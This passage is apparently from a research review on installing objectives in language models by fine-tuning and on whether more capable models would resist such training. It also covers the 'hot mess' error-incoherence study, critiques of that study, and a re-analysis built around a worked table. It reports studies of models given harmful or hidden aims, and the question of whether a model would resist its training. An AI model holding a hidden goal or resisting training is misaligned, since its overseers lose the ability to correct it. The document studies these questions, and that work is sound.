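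This objection has no complete answer, because the experiments do not measure how likely each aim is. They are evidence against one optimistic idea, that a capable model would reject a pointless or harmful aim simply because it was intelligent. Evidence about likelihood has to come from models whose aims nobody installed, such as the o3 checkpoints, or from studies of which lesson a model learns when its training data fits several.

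*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that neither people nor powerful AI systems keep their goals completely separate from the rest of their minds. The degree of separation varies, which makes their behaviour more or less flexible. The paper therefore focuses on how much general capability a developer must give up for more separation, rather than on whether separation is possible, and argues that the future depends partly on this trade-off.

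Llama 3.1 8B lost only a little medical ability after fine-tuning, which suggests that at least simple aims can be changed without making a model much less capable. But this early result comes from one small model, and giving a much more capable model a long-range aim could reduce its abilities more.

### Would more capable models resist?

Most of the models in these experiments are openly available, and all of them are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. Fine-tuning might install a strange objective in a weak model only because the model can't detect how badly the objective fits with everything else it has learned. A stronger model might detect the conflict and resist the training, or become incoherent.

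The evidence on this is mixed. Arcadia Alignment found that more capable ordinary models generally had more coherent preferences, though the pattern was less regular among the best ones. Models that started with more coherent preferences also tended to lose more of that coherence when researchers trained them on narrow harmful data. This could be because capable models have firmer values for the training to disrupt, or simply because higher scores have more room to drop.

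Some larger and newer models were damaged less, but their objectives and training methods also differed. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to install the same objective in models of several sizes from one family, using the same method, and measure each model's ability, coherence and pursuit of the objective.

Graham and colleagues tested much stronger chat models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, without fine-tuning them, and found that the models rarely contradicted themselves. The result shows how coherent a frontier model is before fine-tuning, and so how much coherence a future installation experiment would have to preserve.

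### The "hot mess" hypothesis

The thesis would face a different problem if more capable models pursued goals less consistently, whatever the goal. The high-capability end of Bostrom's graph would then be nearly empty, regardless of which goals experimenters had installed in less capable models.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for such a trend in the mistakes that models make. They divided a model's error into two parts:

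error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same each time it attempts a task, and variance is the part that changes. If the right answer is A, a model that always answers B has high bias, while one that switches at random between A, B and C has high variance. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

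The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and a family of Qwen3 models on knowledge, science, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

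The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, but the second trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

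They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, however, they exclude badly chosen goals that developers train for, which they still consider a problem. An installed objective is such a goal. The method also needs a known right answer, so it reveals little about hidden objectives.

### Problems with the measure

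Critics objected that the study's conclusions went well beyond its results. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that error-incoherence measures the share of error that is inconsistent, not how much error there is. A model that rarely fails can score close to 1 if its few failures are random, so a high score does not show that a model cannot pursue a goal. The critique also notes that larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion.

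In a reply, the paper's side accepted that "coherence" was too broad a word and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, still expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

Graham and colleagues found a more basic problem when they re-examined the data. For multiple-choice questions where each attempt gives one letter, the score for a single question is approximately:

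error-incoherence ≈ (1 − p_common) / (1 − p_right)

p_common is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer, and p_right is the share that give the right answer. If a model answers correctly eight times out of nine, both shares are 8/9 and the score is 1, the maximum. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once, the score is (1/9) / (8/9), or 0.125. The model that is usually right therefore scores as far more incoherent, although both models give their most common answer equally often.

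The same thing happens across a whole test, where the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one divided by the number of wrong answers. In an invented example, two models each answer 100 questions ten times:

| Invented figures | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 40 | 2 |
| Questions it gets right eight times out of ten | 20 | 10 |
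| Questions it always gets right | 40 | 88 |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 440 | 40 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The stronger model changes its answer half as often, but its score is more than five times as high, because it makes far fewer consistent mistakes.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They also fell with model size on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. So the data give little reason to think larger models are less consistent, and on the more natural measures they are more consistent.

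This re-analysis covered model size but not the finding about longer reasoning, which matters more for installed objectives. Most objectives that researchers have installed can be expressed in a single reply or a short task. If an objective took hundreds of steps, random errors would have more time to accumulate, and a model might fail to achieve it even if training had installed it perfectly.

Separating bias from variance could also help to test installed aims directly, by measuring errors against the chosen aim instead of the right answer. The three authority models acted for their targets in only about 70% of new tasks. If an experimenter repeated each task many times, a model that failed on the same tasks every time might have a competing aim that overrides the chosen one in those situations, while a model that failed at random would have held its aim only weakly. Repeating this with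 larger models would show whether more capable models hold a chosen aim more firmly.
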